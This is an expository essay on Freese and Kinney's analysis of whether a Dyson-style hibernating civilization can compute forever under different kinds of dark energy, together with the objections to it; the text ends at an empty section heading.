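# Freese and Kinney on whether life can last forever in an accelerating universe

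## Dyson's scheme for endless life and why a cosmological constant defeats it

In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (2002), the physicists Katherine Freese and William Kinney asked whether life could keep computing forever in a universe whose expansion is speeding up. They concluded that it could if whatever drives the acceleration thins out over time in a suitable way. If it never thins out, the amount of computing is finite, as Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman had already found in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000). Both results build on a scheme from Freeman Dyson's *Time without end* (1979), written when physicists thought the expansion was slowing down.

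### Expansion, dark energy and the event horizon

Distances between galaxies grow with time unless gravity holds the galaxies together. Cosmologists track this growth with a scale factor, a(t), which multiplies all such distances. Its fractional rate of growth is the Hubble rate, H. Matter's gravity acts to slow the expansion, but observations of distant supernovae in the late 1990s showed that the expansion is accelerating. Cosmologists call whatever causes this acceleration "dark energy".

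Kinds of dark energy differ in their equation of state, w, which is pressure divided by energy density. If w is constant, the density changes as a^(-3(1+w)) as space expands. Ordinary matter has almost no pressure, so its w is about 0 and its density falls in inverse proportion to volume. Expansion accelerates when the dominant component has w below -1/3. The cosmological constant, Λ, has w = -1, so the exponent is zero and its density never changes. Once Λ dominates the energy density, H settles at a fixed positive value and distances grow exponentially.

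If the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, every observer has an event horizon, a boundary beyond which no event can ever affect them. For a cosmological constant of roughly the observed size, Krauss and Starkman put the horizon about 18 billion light-years away. Galaxies outside our local supercluster will drift towards it and fade. In about 150 billion years the expansion will have stretched their light by a factor of more than 5,000, and each further 150 billion years will stretch it by the same factor again. A civilization in such a universe can therefore use only a finite amount of matter and energy.

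### Slower thought at lower temperatures

Dyson also assumed a finite stock of energy, but in an open universe that expands forever without accelerating. He wanted to know how long the energy could last if life adapted to the growing cold. His working hypothesis was that consciousness depends on structure rather than on the particular matter that carries it. Life could then continue without flesh and blood, for example in a computer or a cloud of charged dust grains.

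Dyson's "biological scaling hypothesis" gives a way to calculate how the pace of life depends on temperature. It considers a copy of a living creature, made quantum state by quantum state, in which every energy is λ times the corresponding energy in the original. The copy's surroundings are also at λ times the original temperature. According to the hypothesis, the copy is alive, has the same subjective experience, and runs at λ times the speed, so with λ = 1/2 everything takes twice as long. This is plausible because, under the Schrödinger equation, a system's energies set the pace at which it changes. Dyson was clear that no experiment could yet test the idea. The hypothesis compares different copies, each built for its own temperature. It doesn't describe what happens when a particular lizard gets cold, since a lizard's metabolism changes exponentially with temperature.

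If life runs at a speed proportional to temperature, clock time is a poor measure of how much of it a creature gets. Dyson used subjective time instead:

u = f ∫ T dt

T is the creature's operating temperature, and f is a constant, 1/(300 kelvin-seconds), chosen so that a human at about 300 K experiences about one unit of u, or "moment of consciousness", per second. Freese and Kinney give a second reason for the formula. By the uncertainty relation between energy and time, a system at temperature T needs a time of at least about ħ/kT to change its state, so the number of computations it can make per second is proportional to T. In this interpretation, u is the number of computations, and endless life means that u is infinite.

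The energy bill follows from a quantity Dyson called complexity, Q, the entropy a creature or society produces per unit of subjective time. A person gives off about 200 watts at 300 K, which works out at some 10^23 bits per moment. For the whole human species the figure is about 10^33. Heat is entropy multiplied by temperature, and the entropy itself accumulates at a rate proportional to T, so the power consumed is

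m = k f Q T^2

The rate of thinking falls in proportion to the thinker's temperature T, while its power consumption falls as T^2, so each thought takes less energy as the thinker cools. If T falls as t^(-a), subjective time is the integral of t^(-a), which grows without limit if a is at most 1. Total energy is the integral of t^(-2a), which stays finite if a is above 1/2. Any cooling schedule with a above 1/2 and at most 1 would therefore seem to give infinite subjective time on a finite amount of energy. Freese and Kinney call this combination Dyson's condition.

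### Waste heat and hibernation

The difficulty is getting rid of the heat. In empty space the only way out is radiation, and Dyson proved that a radiator containing N electrons can emit at most a power proportional to N T^3. (The more familiar T^4 law is for opaque bodies; a radiator reaches Dyson's ceiling only if it is thin enough to be transparent.) As the society cools, its heat production falls as T^2 but the ceiling on emission falls as T^3, and below a certain temperature the ceiling is the lower of the two. The lowest workable temperature is

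T_min = (Q/N) × 10^-12 K

With Q at 10^33 and the 10^42 or so electrons of the Earth's biosphere as the radiator, the minimum temperature comes to 10^-21 K. Once a society has cooled to that temperature, it uses energy at a constant rate and eventually exhausts any finite store. Adding electrons to the radiator helps only until matter runs out, and a society can simplify itself only so far before it stops being a society.

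Dyson's remedy was hibernation, with the society awake for only a fraction g of the time, called the active fraction. While it sleeps, its metabolism stops, but its radiator stays at temperature T and keeps shedding heat left over from the last waking period. This reduces average heat production to k f Q g T^2 and the lowest workable temperature to (Q/N) g × 10^-12 K. If g falls in proportion to T, the society can keep cooling without ever overheating.

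Sleep uses up time in which nobody is thinking, however, so both totals have to be worked out again. Let g and T each fall as t^(-p):

- subjective time is proportional to ∫ g T dt = ∫ t^(-2p) dt, which is infinite if p is at most 1/2;
- energy is proportional to ∫ g T^2 dt = ∫ t^(-3p) dt, which is finite if p is above 1/3.

Dyson's condition therefore holds for any p above 1/3 and at most 1/2. At 1/2, subjective time grows only as the logarithm of t, but it still grows without limit. Dyson's own example was p = 3/8. Subjective time then increases as t^(1/4), so a society doubles the amount of life it has lived by the time the universe is sixteen times older. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could run forever on about 6 × 10^37 ergs, which is only a few hours of the Sun's output.

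The society must also stay warmer than the radiation that fills space, because heat flows only from warmer to colder. At present this radiation is chiefly the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang, at 2.7 K. Its temperature is inversely proportional to the scale factor. When matter dominates, the scale factor grows as t^(2/3), so the background cools as t^(-2/3). The fastest cooling in Dyson's window is t^(-1/2), which is slower, so the background stays colder than the society and the ratio of their temperatures keeps growing. Freese and Kinney state the requirement as p < q for a background that cools as t^(-q), and the whole window satisfies it in a matter-dominated universe, where q is 2/3.

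### The temperature floor

At first sight a cosmological constant ought to make things easier. Exponential expansion cools the microwave background exponentially, which is faster than any power of t. But the event horizon brings radiation of its own. Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking showed in 1977, in work reviewed in *Adventures in de Sitter space*, that an observer inside such a horizon detects thermal radiation, much as a black hole's horizon gives the hole a temperature. In natural units, where ħ, c and k all equal 1, the horizon temperature is

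T_H = H/2π

*Forecast for the Next Eon* gives a rough picture in which a body at this temperature radiates most strongly at wavelengths about as long as the distance to the horizon. *Observational Implications of Cosmological Event Horizons* explains that expansion does not dilute this radiation as it dilutes the microwave background, because quantum fluctuations continuously replenish it. The horizon temperature can fall only if the expansion rate H falls, a possibility that Freese and Kinney went on to exploit. Under a cosmological constant, H is constant, so q is zero and no schedule in Dyson's window satisfies p < q.

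*DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) combines data from a large survey of galaxies and quasars with measurements of the microwave background. It finds a present Hubble rate of 68.1 kilometres per second per megaparsec, with matter making up 30.4 per cent of the energy density. If the rest is a cosmological constant, H will level off at the present rate multiplied by the square root of 0.696, or about 57 in the same units. The horizon will then be some 17 billion light-years away and have a temperature of 2.2 × 10^-30 K. The microwave background has to cool by a factor of about 10^30 to reach that temperature. Once H levels off, distances will double every 12 billion years, so the cooling will take roughly 1.2 trillion years.

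Published figures are close to these. Zibin, Moss and Scott (2007), in *The Evolution of the Cosmic Microwave Background*, gave about one trillion years. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, gave 2.67 × 10^-30 K and 1.4 trillion years; their temperature corresponds to the present Hubble rate, not the lower value it will settle at. The date is less certain than the temperature. Stars will still be shining a trillion years from now, and *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context* points to later sources of photons, such as evaporating black holes and possibly decaying protons, that could keep space above the floor for many orders of magnitude longer. These sources would delay the date at which space reaches the floor but would not lower the floor itself.

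Krauss and Starkman concluded that infinite subjective time and finite energy consumption are then incompatible. (They went on to argue that life is finite in any expanding universe, but the case against a cosmological constant does not need the wider claim.) The reason can be read off Dyson's formulas. Subjective time is f ∫ g T dt and energy is k f Q ∫ g T^2 dt, which has one extra factor of T inside the integral. If T never drops below T_H, that extra factor is never smaller than T_H, and so

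E ≥ k Q T_H u

Each unit of subjective time requires at least k Q T_H of energy. Hibernation does not lower this minimum, because g appears in the integrals for both energy and subjective time. A hibernating society uses less energy but experiences proportionally less time. Since the minimum is constant, an infinite amount of subjective time requires infinite energy.

A society of humanity's complexity would need only about 3 × 10^-20 joules per moment, roughly ten times the minimum energy dissipated by erasing one bit of information at room temperature. Converting the Sun's entire mass into energy would sustain such a society for at most 6 × 10^66 moments. In practice it would get fewer, because its radiator would have to be warmer than its surroundings to lose any heat.

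Refrigeration cannot lower this minimum. A society could in principle cool itself below T_H and so produce less heat per moment, but it would have to pump that heat into warmer surroundings. Even with an ideal refrigerator, the work of pumping exactly cancels the saving, so the total is still k Q T_H.

Shielding looks more promising, but a shielded society would still have to discard entropy. Davies, Thomas and Zahariade (2020), in *Heat shield for de Sitter space*, calculated that a particle detector would register nothing inside a perfectly reflecting box of fixed size in an exponentially expanding space, which means the walls screen out the horizon's heat. Their model has one dimension of space and one of time, but they expected a similar result in four dimensions. A society living in such a box would produce entropy, and a finite box with finite energy can hold only so much. The surplus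 would have to go outside, where discarding each unit of entropy would take as much energy as it would without the box.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) observed in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that a civilization need not send its entropy into the cosmic background while it has other out-of-equilibrium objects that can absorb it. This removes much of the reason to wait for a colder sky before starting to compute, but it does not make the supply of such objects infinite.

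### Why the horizon radiation is no fuel

The horizon's radiation never runs out, so if a society could draw energy from it indefinitely, that would undo the argument, which assumes a finite store of energy. In *Scientific Eschatology*, Noyes and Lindesay suggested that a clever society could do this by focusing heat from part of the horizon onto a boiler hotter than the horizon itself and running an engine between the boiler and a cooler condenser.

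The proposal conflicts with the second law of thermodynamics. Mirrors and lenses cannot make a target hotter than the source of the radiation they collect, and moving heat from the horizon into a hotter boiler would take at least as much work as the engine could return. An engine can run on horizon heat only if it can discharge heat into something colder than the horizon. Nothing is naturally colder, and anything a society cools for this purpose warms up again. Krauss and Starkman likewise pointed out that cooling such an object takes more free energy than the society can then extract.

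Their second reason was that there is no separate store of photons to harvest. A detector responds as if it were in a warm bath of radiation, but the surrounding space does not have the energy and pressure of such a bath. Ordinary radiation has positive pressure equal to a third of its energy density. Davies and colleagues note that in the standard vacuum state of an exponentially expanding space, the quantum contribution has the same form as a cosmological constant and amounts to a small correction to Λ. Extracting energy would mean reducing the vacuum energy itself, which is constant by assumption.

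Even if energy were freely available, a civilization would still have to dispose of its entropy. Inside one event horizon, it can dispose of no more than the horizon can hold, which is about 3 × 10^122 in units of Boltzmann's constant according to *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026). Since Q is entropy per unit of subjective time, a society of humanity's complexity would reach that limit in fewer than 10^90 units of subjective time. The true maximum is probably well below this. Krauss and Starkman argued in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004) that any observer in an accelerating universe can process significantly less information than the entropy of the horizon.

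## How Freese and Kinney derive their result, and what the condition should be

Dyson's scheme fails with a cosmological constant because the horizon temperature stops falling. Other kinds of dark energy thin out as space expands, so H and the horizon temperature keep falling. Freese and Kinney test whether they fall fast enough by requiring p < q, where the background cools as t^(-q). Dyson's scheme allows p from just above 1/3 up to 1/2, so some allowed p meets this condition whenever q is greater than 1/3.

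Freese and Kinney assume that the temperature of the horizon radiation stays proportional to H even while H changes. In an accelerating universe, H multiplied by the scale factor keeps growing, so H falls more slowly than the temperature of the microwave background. The microwave background eventually becomes colder than the horizon radiation, so the horizon radiation is the background that matters here. To find q, Freese and Kinney calculate how quickly H falls for three kinds of acceleration.

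### Dark energy with a constant w above -1

In a flat universe, H^2 is proportional to the energy density. (Assuming flatness is safe, because accelerated expansion makes any curvature negligible.) Dark energy with a constant w thins out at a fractional rate of 3(1+w)H. Once it dominates, H^2 falls at that rate too, and H falls at half of it:

dH/dt = -(3/2)(1+w)H^2

The solution is simplest in terms of the Hubble time, 1/H. If H starts at H_0, then after a further time t

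1/H = 1/H_0 + (3/2)(1+w)t

The Hubble time grows steadily, so at late times H is proportional to 1/t and q is 1. This is larger than every p in Dyson's window, so all of them work. The second term vanishes and leaves H constant only when w = -1.

With w = -0.9, for example, the Hubble time grows by 0.15 years per year. It doubles, and the horizon temperature halves, after about 6.7 times the initial Hubble time. The Hubble time is now about 14 billion years, so the first halving would take roughly 95 billion years if dark energy already made up all the energy density. The next would take twice as long. With w = -0.99, every halving would take ten times longer, but q, and therefore the eventual form of the cooling, would be the same.

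The event horizon also recedes in this kind of universe, but a society gains no new supplies as a result. At w = -0.9, the distance to the horizon grows in proportion to t, while distances between galaxies grow as t^6.7, so galaxies still pass out of reach and the stock of energy is finite.

Vakili (2026), in *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe*, finds the same scaling for the minimum energy needed to erase information. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings. If T is the horizon temperature, this minimum falls as 1/t for any constant w above -1 and stays constant when w = -1. Vakili also gives a corrected temperature for a horizon whose size is changing. When w is constant, the correction only multiplies the temperature by a constant, 0.925 at w = -0.9, so q is still 1.

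### Quintessence

Quintessence is dark energy made of a field, φ, whose value changes slowly. The field moves towards lower potential energy, V, much as a ball rolls downhill, and the expansion of space slows it like friction. Freese and Kinney take V to be proportional to φ^n with n negative, so V falls towards zero ever more gently as φ grows, without reaching a minimum.

They use the slow-roll approximation, in which friction limits the field's speed and nearly all its energy is potential energy. H is then proportional to the square root of V, or φ^(n/2). The speed dφ/dt is proportional to the slope of V divided by H. Since the slope varies as φ^(n-1), the speed varies as φ^(n/2 - 1). Integrating this shows that φ grows as t^(2/(4-n)) at late times. Substituting that into φ^(n/2) gives

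H proportional to t^(-q), with q = |n|/(4+|n|)

For q to exceed 1/3, |n| must exceed 2. This is the paper's requirement that n be below -2.

| n | q | Growth in the universe's age needed to halve the horizon temperature | Values of p that pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0.2 | 32-fold | None |
| -2 | 1/3 | 8-fold | None |
| -4 | 0.5 | 4-fold | Above 1/3 and below 1/2 |
| -6 | 0.6 | 3.2-fold | All of Dyson's window |

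At n = -2 the test narrowly fails, since p would have to be both above and below 1/3. As |n| grows, q approaches 1. It equals 1 for an exponential potential, which gives a constant w and so belongs to the first case.

The formula for q agrees with earlier work on inflation, the burst of accelerated expansion that many cosmologists think took place just after the Big Bang. Barrow and Liddle, in *Perturbation Spectra from Intermediate Inflation*, find that potentials of this type make the scale factor grow as the exponential of a power of t, and H then falls at exactly the rate above. They also show that the slow-roll approximation becomes more accurate with time, so it is well suited to a question about the infinite future.

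### Cardassian expansion

The third case has no dark energy at all. In a proposal by Freese and Lewis, in *Cardassian Expansion*, the universe contains only matter and radiation, but the law relating H to density has an extra term. (They took the name from a Star Trek race bent on taking over the universe.) With ν for the exponent, which the paper also calls n, the law is

H^2 = Aρ + Bρ^ν

Here ρ is the density of matter and radiation, A is the usual constant and B is a new one. For ν below 2/3 the second term eventually dominates and the expansion accelerates.

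Matter density falls as the scale factor to the power -3, so the new term falls as the scale factor to the power -3ν. Dark energy with w = ν - 1 thins out at the same rate, so the first case applies unchanged. For example, ν = 0.1 gives the same late expansion as w = -0.9. Any ν between 0 and 2/3 therefore gives acceleration with q = 1. At ν = 0 the new term is constant and acts like a cosmological constant.

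### How w can approach -1 while H falls to zero

In the quintessence case, w drifts towards -1 as the field moves onto flatter parts of its potential and behaves more like a cosmological constant. For V proportional to φ^n, 1+w shrinks as t^(-4/(4+|n|)). H still falls to zero, so the fixed temperature floor does not return even as w approaches -1.

The equation for dH/dt explains why. It holds when w varies, provided w describes everything that contributes to the expansion, and it then gives

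1/H = 1/H_0 + (3/2) ∫ (1+w) dt

H falls to zero if this integral grows without limit, and levels off at a positive value if the integral converges. With n = -1, 1+w shrinks as t^(-0.8), which is slow enough for the integral to diverge. If 1+w shrank as t^(-2) instead, the integral would converge. For example, if 1+w were 0.1 when the universe's age was one Hubble time, the Hubble time would then grow by at most 15 per cent, and H would settle at about 87 per cent of its starting value. The temperature would therefore have a floor in the t^(-2) case but not in the n = -1 case, even though w tends to -1 in both.

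The shape of the potential far from the field's present value is therefore crucial. Freese and Kinney's potentials fall all the way to zero. Adding even a tiny positive constant to one of them would make H level off and bring back the floor. Physicists commonly assume there is no such constant. *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* (2024) describes the simplest models of this kind as having a true vacuum energy of zero. The models assume this value without explaining it.

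### Why any negative n will do

In their abstract, Freese and Kinney call n < -2 a requirement, but their calculation shows only that it is sufficient. The threshold comes from their choice to let the active fraction g fall at the same rate as the temperature T. They describe this as "the minimum amount of hibernation" that lets a society get rid of its heat, and note that other authors had made the same assumption. But Dyson had offered it as one possible strategy, and Krauss and Starkman had introduced it with the words "for example".

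Dyson's limit on radiated heat only requires g to stay below some multiple of T. A society may sleep more than the minimum. Let T fall as t^(-a) and g as t^(-b), with a and b chosen separately. The conditions for endless life become:

- a is less than q, so that the society stays warmer than the horizon radiation;
- b is at least a, so that it can radiate its waste heat;
- a + b is at most 1, so that subjective time is infinite;
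- 2a + b is greater than 1, so that the energy used is finite.

The potential with n = -1 fails the original test because its q is 0.2. But a = 0.15 and b = 0.75 meet all four conditions, with a + b = 0.9 and 2a + b = 1.05. For any positive q, we can choose any a below q and no greater than 1/2, and set b = 1 - a. Then a + b is 1, so subjective time grows as the logarithm of t, while 2a + b is 1 + a, so the energy is finite. Since q is positive for every negative n, every potential in Freese and Kinney's family allows endless life within Dyson's framework.

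H need not fall as a power of t. One unit of subjective time uses an amount of energy proportional to T. Suppose a society lives one unit, sleeps until it can live the next at half the temperature, and repeats this forever. Each unit uses half as much energy as the one before, so the total never exceeds twice the first amount, while the number of units lived has no limit. If the waste heat takes a long time to escape, the society can sleep longer. This strategy requires only that the horizon temperature eventually fall below any given value, however slowly.

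Under a cosmological constant, each moment of life takes at least a fixed amount of energy, and extra sleep cannot reduce that minimum. H cannot rise as long as w never drops below -1, so the two results together give an exact condition. Within Dyson's framework, life can be endless if H tends to zero and cannot be if H levels off above zero. Freese and Kinney said they could not comment in general on equations of state that vary with time. By this condition, the outcome in those cases depends on whether the integral of 1+w diverges.

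With slow cooling, subjective time still grows slowly. It grows as t^(1-a-b) when a + b is below 1, and the energy condition keeps that exponent below a, which is below q. With n = -1, doubling the amount of life already lived therefore takes more than a 32-fold increase in the universe's age for any allowed a and b. With a = 0.15 and b = 0.75, it takes an increase of about 1,000-fold. Dyson's schedule needs a 16-fold increase.

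It also depends more heavily on hibernation. When the universe is a million times older, a society following Dyson's schedule will have cut the fraction of time it spends awake by a factor of about 180, compared with about 32,000 for b = 0.75. If sleeping uses even a little energy, this difference could matter a great deal.

This relaxed threshold appears to be unpublished. The follow-up literature is small, and a State University of New York record lists 13 Scopus citations for Freese and Kinney's article. The closest published argument is an older one from John Barrow and Frank Tipler's *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), which McCabe restates in *Universe creation on a computer* (2018). They argue that because the energy needed to process one bit is proportional to temperature, there may be no upper limit on the information a finite amount of energy can process if the temperature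 tends to zero. This argument does not tie waking time to temperature, but it also leaves out Dyson's limit on radiating heat and doesn't deal with quintessence.

Bennett and colleagues use similar reasoning in a simple model of a computer with a fixed energy store. If its surroundings are cooling, the computer can erase more bits in total by waiting. They assume the surroundings can absorb any amount of heat, and caution that the conclusion may fail if the accessible part of the surroundings is finite.

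By contrast, Barrow and Hervik, in *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*, expect information processing to die out under stable quintessence, as it does under a cosmological constant. But their civilizations get their energy from uneven expansion. If space expands at different rates in different directions, light travelling in those directions cools unequally, and a machine can run on the temperature difference. Accelerated expansion evens out these differences too quickly for the machine to run forever. Their civilizations therefore lose a continuing supply of energy, whereas a society following Dyson's scheme lives on a finite store that it already has.

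### Quantum computing and the energy bill

Freese and Kinney also ask whether quantum computers would change the answer. A quantum computer with Q quantum bits can be in a superposition of 2^Q states. They suppose that it could operate on all these states for the energy that an ordinary computer spends on Q bits. A society of complexity Q could then run on hardware of complexity log2(Q), and its power consumption while awake would fall from k f Q T^2 to k f log2(Q) T^2.

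For a society as complex as humanity, Q is 10^33 and log2(Q) is about 110. Using log2(Q) in place of Q would reduce the energy required by a factor of about 10^31. Dyson's estimate for running such a society forever would drop from a few hours of the Sun's output to about two-thirds of a joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple from the floor to a table.

Freese and Kinney call their estimate optimistic, and I think it is extremely optimistic. Measuring a superposition of many states returns only one outcome, not a separate usable result for each state. Quantum algorithms greatly reduce the number of steps for some problems but only modestly for others. The best possible quantum algorithm for searching an unsorted list, for instance, needs about the square root of the usual number of steps, which is far more than the logarithm. There is also no reason to think that all the entropy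 a living society produces comes from calculations that a quantum computer could shorten.

But their conclusion does not depend on the size of the saving. For a society of fixed complexity, replacing Q with log2(Q) multiplies the energy it needs by a constant, which cannot make an infinite total finite. Under a cosmological constant, even the full factor of 10^31 would only raise the number of moments the Sun's mass could support from 6 × 10^66 to about 5 × 10^97.

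## Objections to computing forever on finite resources

The calculations so far describe a society by its temperature, its complexity and the share of time it spends awake. A real society would also need a body, a clock and a memory. Krauss and Starkman argued that these could not work forever, even if the surroundings kept cooling. The falling temperature of the horizon radiation also does not by itself rule out rare and violent events.

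### Radiation from a receding horizon

Bousso concludes in *Cosmology and the S-matrix* (2004) that, under a cosmological constant, horizon radiation eventually wears down any structure, including an observer. The horizon emits about one quantum of radiation per Hubble time, with a wavelength comparable to the distance to the horizon. Neither the rate nor the energy per quantum ever changes, so the total energy emitted over unlimited time is infinite.

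If w is constant and above -1, the rate and the energy per quantum both fall as 1/t, so the power falls as 1/t^2 and the total energy is finite. Bousso found that the total from the time when dark energy began to dominate is comparable to the energy of a single quantum with a wavelength of the present Hubble distance, about 14 billion light-years. At w = -0.9 the formula gives about seven such quanta.

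For quintessence with n between -4 and 0, the power of the horizon radiation falls too slowly for the total energy to be finite. This need not rule out computing forever, since the radiation cannot heat a body above the horizon temperature, which still falls to zero.

Thermal radiation also occasionally produces something far more energetic than a typical quantum, even a black hole. The chance that an object of energy E appears within one Hubble time is roughly e^(-E/kT), where T is the horizon temperature. For a one-kilogram object at the minimum temperature of 2.2 × 10^-30 K, the chance is about e^(-3 × 10^69). Under a cosmological constant this chance is the same in every Hubble time, so such an object is certain to appear eventually, and any observer who survives long enough will end up inside a black hole.

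When w is above -1, the exponent grows as the horizon cools, and the risks for all future Hubble times add up to a finite sum. Bousso showed that this sum is exponentially small when kT is well below E. Nearly all the risk comes at the start, and the total over infinite time is smaller than the risk in a single Hubble time under a cosmological constant with the same initial temperature.

Bousso's derivation is rigorous only for w very close to -1, though he expected the same behaviour at least up to w = -2/3. Freese and Kinney's result for constant w extends to -1/3. The sum of the risks also converges if H falls as any power of t, which covers all their quintessence potentials, but diverges if H falls more slowly than 1/log t. So an H that tends to zero is not quite enough for a society that has to avoid rare disasters.

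The horizon radiation might be useful, because as the horizon grows, the energy needed to hold a given amount of entropy falls as fast as the temperature does. Bousso concluded that fluctuations of any complexity will eventually appear, but they would consist of massless fields such as light, and he did not claim that they could form a working instrument. Rudelius pointed out in *Asymptotic Observables and the Swampland* (2022) that the ordinary matter and radiation reaching an observer remain finite. Building ever more complex equipment would require harnessing the entropy of the horizon radiation, and it is unclear whether anyone could do this.

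### The ground state

Krauss and Starkman's most general objection concerns the society's own body. A computer can in principle run on arbitrarily little energy if it works slowly, stays in thermal equilibrium with its surroundings and never discards information. A society with finite memory cannot meet the last condition, because it must erase old records to make room for new ones. Erasure releases heat, which leaves the body and its energy store in a lower energy state.

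Endless computation of this kind therefore needs an endless series of lower energy states. The total energy could be finite if the levels crowded together just above the lowest one, the ground state, but Krauss and Starkman argued that no finite system has such levels. A hydrogen atom has infinitely many levels, but they crowd together at the top, near the energy at which the electron escapes. They added that a body gains no new states by emitting massless particles of ever lower energy, because a finite material system cannot confine them.

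Once a body's thermal energy, kT, is far below the gap between its ground state and the next energy level, the body can hardly emit or absorb energy. It may still store information, but it can't process any. For an electron in a box one metre wide, the gap corresponds to about 10^-14 K. A society that started at 300 K and followed Dyson's p = 3/8 schedule would reach that temperature in roughly 10^54 years.

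Freese and Kinney replied that this argument holds only when the horizon has a fixed size. The horizon sets the longest wavelength at which a field can behave as a quantum system, and therefore a minimum energy proportional to H. If the horizon grows, that minimum falls and lower states become available. In their view, the system then reaches its ground state only after infinite subjective time. They called this reply speculative and wanted a more quantitative version. They also doubted that such a system "can truly be considered 'finite'".

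The weakness in the reply is that the new states belong to fields that fill the whole volume inside the horizon. A solid object's energy levels depend on its size and composition, so they do not change when the horizon doubles in radius. A growing horizon therefore gives the society a colder place to send its heat, but does not help a frozen body release that heat.

Dyson's scaling hypothesis avoids the problem only by assuming that every energy level can be lowered. It doesn't explain how to do this with a fixed stock of matter.

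### Dyson's expanding cloud

Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, accepted the ground-state argument for any system that keeps its information in devices of fixed size, and for any digital system whose states have a fixed energy gap. He proposed that life could escape by becoming analog, storing and processing information in continuous quantities such as positions and angles. His example was the Black Cloud from Fred Hoyle's science-fiction novel, a living cloud of dust grains that interact through electric and magnetic forces.

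Each grain could be frozen in its own ground state while the cloud stayed active. The relevant temperature, T, is that of the grains' random motion. Electric and gravitational energies vary inversely with distance, so the cloud's size L has to grow as 1/T. The volume open to each grain then grows as L^3, while the range of its momentum shrinks as L^(-1/2) in each of three directions, so the number of quantum states available to it grows as L^(3/2), without limit. The energy levels draw closer together as the cloud expands, so the cloud has no fixed energy gap that would cause it to freeze.

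The energy gaps narrow mainly because the system grows, so a digital machine that recorded its bits in the positions of grains could narrow its gaps too if it kept expanding.

An accelerating universe leaves room for the cloud to keep growing if w is constant and above -1. On Dyson's schedule the cloud grows as t^(3/8), while the horizon grows as t and the largest size at which gravity can hold the cloud together against the expansion grows as t^(2/3). So the cloud stays within both limits if it starts within them.

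Expansion takes energy, because a cloud bound by its own gravity contracts and heats up when it loses energy. But the work needed to spread it out can never exceed its initial binding energy, so the total is finite. The time the grains take to cross the cloud also grows as T^(-3/2). A cloud that thought by moving its grains would therefore slow down more than Dyson's scaling law assumes, although light-speed signals would be fast enough to match the law.

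Dyson did not show how such a cloud could live, and he had admitted in 1979 that nobody could imagine in detail how it would maintain itself. Krauss and Starkman reported his proposal in a 1999 magazine article, *The Fate of Life in the Universe*, and answered that "over the long haul life is digital", but they gave no calculation. In the abstract of a talk at NASA, *Life in the Universe*, Dyson attributed the dispute to different ideas about the information life must process. The physics supports his narrower point that the ground-state argument doesn't apply to a body that can expand forever.

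### Sleeping and waking

Dyson's scheme also relies on hibernation, and a sleeping society needs something to wake it. Krauss and Starkman pointed out that an ordinary alarm clock has to run while everyone is asleep. If the clock obeys Dyson's scaling law and stays at the society's temperature, its energy use is proportional to ∫ T^2 dt, without the active fraction g that reduces the society's own use. When T falls as t^(-p), this integral becomes ∫ t^(-2p) dt, which is infinite for every p in Dyson's window.

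A better clock would use energy only when it rang. If each alarm used energy proportional to the temperature T, a society that halved its temperature between wakings would use a finite total amount of energy on alarms. Krauss and Starkman again object with the ground-state argument, since infinitely many alarms would need infinitely many lower energy states.

Their magazine article describes such a clock, in which two balls start far apart, drift towards each other and ring a bell when they collide. Longer sleeps require slower balls, and eventually the uncertainty principle makes the collision unreliable. Krauss and Starkman did not work out the limit, but it can be estimated easily. Over a time τ, the uncertainty in the position of a ball of mass m grows to at least about √(ħτ/m). That uncertainty must stay below the starting distance d, so the longest usable sleep is about md^2/ħ. For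 one-kilogram balls a metre apart, that is 3 × 10^26 years.

For the same balls to time longer sleeps, the distance d must grow as the square root of the sleep time τ. On Dyson's schedule, a society that wakes for one unit of subjective time per cycle must sleep for a time proportional to t^(2p), so d grows as t^p, the same rate as Dyson's cloud. A cloud that solved the ground-state problem would therefore also have room for this clock.

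The heavier hibernation that makes endless life possible for every negative n is harder to time. With n = -1 and the schedule a = 0.15 and b = 0.75, sleeps lengthen as t^0.9, so d must grow as t^0.45. The horizon grows only as t^0.2, so the clock eventually outgrows it. In general, finite energy use requires sleeps to lengthen faster than t^(1-q), so a two-ball clock can fit inside the horizon only if q is above 1/3. This condition happens to match Freese and Kinney's original threshold of n < -2. Even then, if a sleep lasted much longer than a Hubble time, the expansion would carry freely moving balls apart.

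Krauss and Starkman allowed that another kind of alarm, perhaps part of the organism, might stay above the quantum limit forever, but they said nobody had proposed a specific mechanism that was reliable and used finite energy.

The clocks that wake a hibernating society can also break. Nobody is awake to repair them, and a finite number of particles limits the supply of spare parts. Failures caused by heat become rarer as the temperature falls, and their rate can drop quickly enough to keep the total risk finite. But quantum tunnelling, in which particles pass through energy barriers they don't have the energy to climb, continues even at absolute zero. If it causes failures at a constant rate per year, a failure is eventually certain, and hibernation raises the risk between thoughts by putting more years between them. Krauss and Starkman noted that the hibernating beings face the same danger.

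This danger may take a very long time to arrive. In Dyson's 1979 paper, large objects eventually tunnel into black holes and evaporate. Sandberg (1998) quoted a half-life of 10^(10^26) years for this process in the mailing-list message *Re: Life in an Open Universe*. Small enough dust grains might avoid it, which was one of Dyson's reasons for imagining life as a cloud. But he also assumed that protons never decay. If they do, all the society's matter will disappear much sooner.

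A body made of finitely many particles also gradually loses contact with its surroundings. The density of microwave background photons falls so quickly that the body will only ever absorb a finite number of them. After the last one, the background can no longer serve as the heat bath that low-energy computing requires, and it can no longer suppress tunnelling, as contact with an environment sometimes does. Losing the background would not by itself stop the body from radiating into empty space.

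Wavelength is a more serious obstacle to losing heat. At 10^-21 K, Dyson's minimum temperature for a society that never hibernates, thermal radiation peaks at a wavelength of about 300 light-years. Dyson's formula gives the most that any radiator could emit, and Krauss and Starkman argued that a body much smaller than the wavelength would emit far less. They suggested that the body would have to grow in step with the scale factor. On Dyson's schedule, it needs to grow only as fast as the wavelength, which is inversely proportional to temperature, and his cloud already grows that fast.

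### Finite memory and repeated experience

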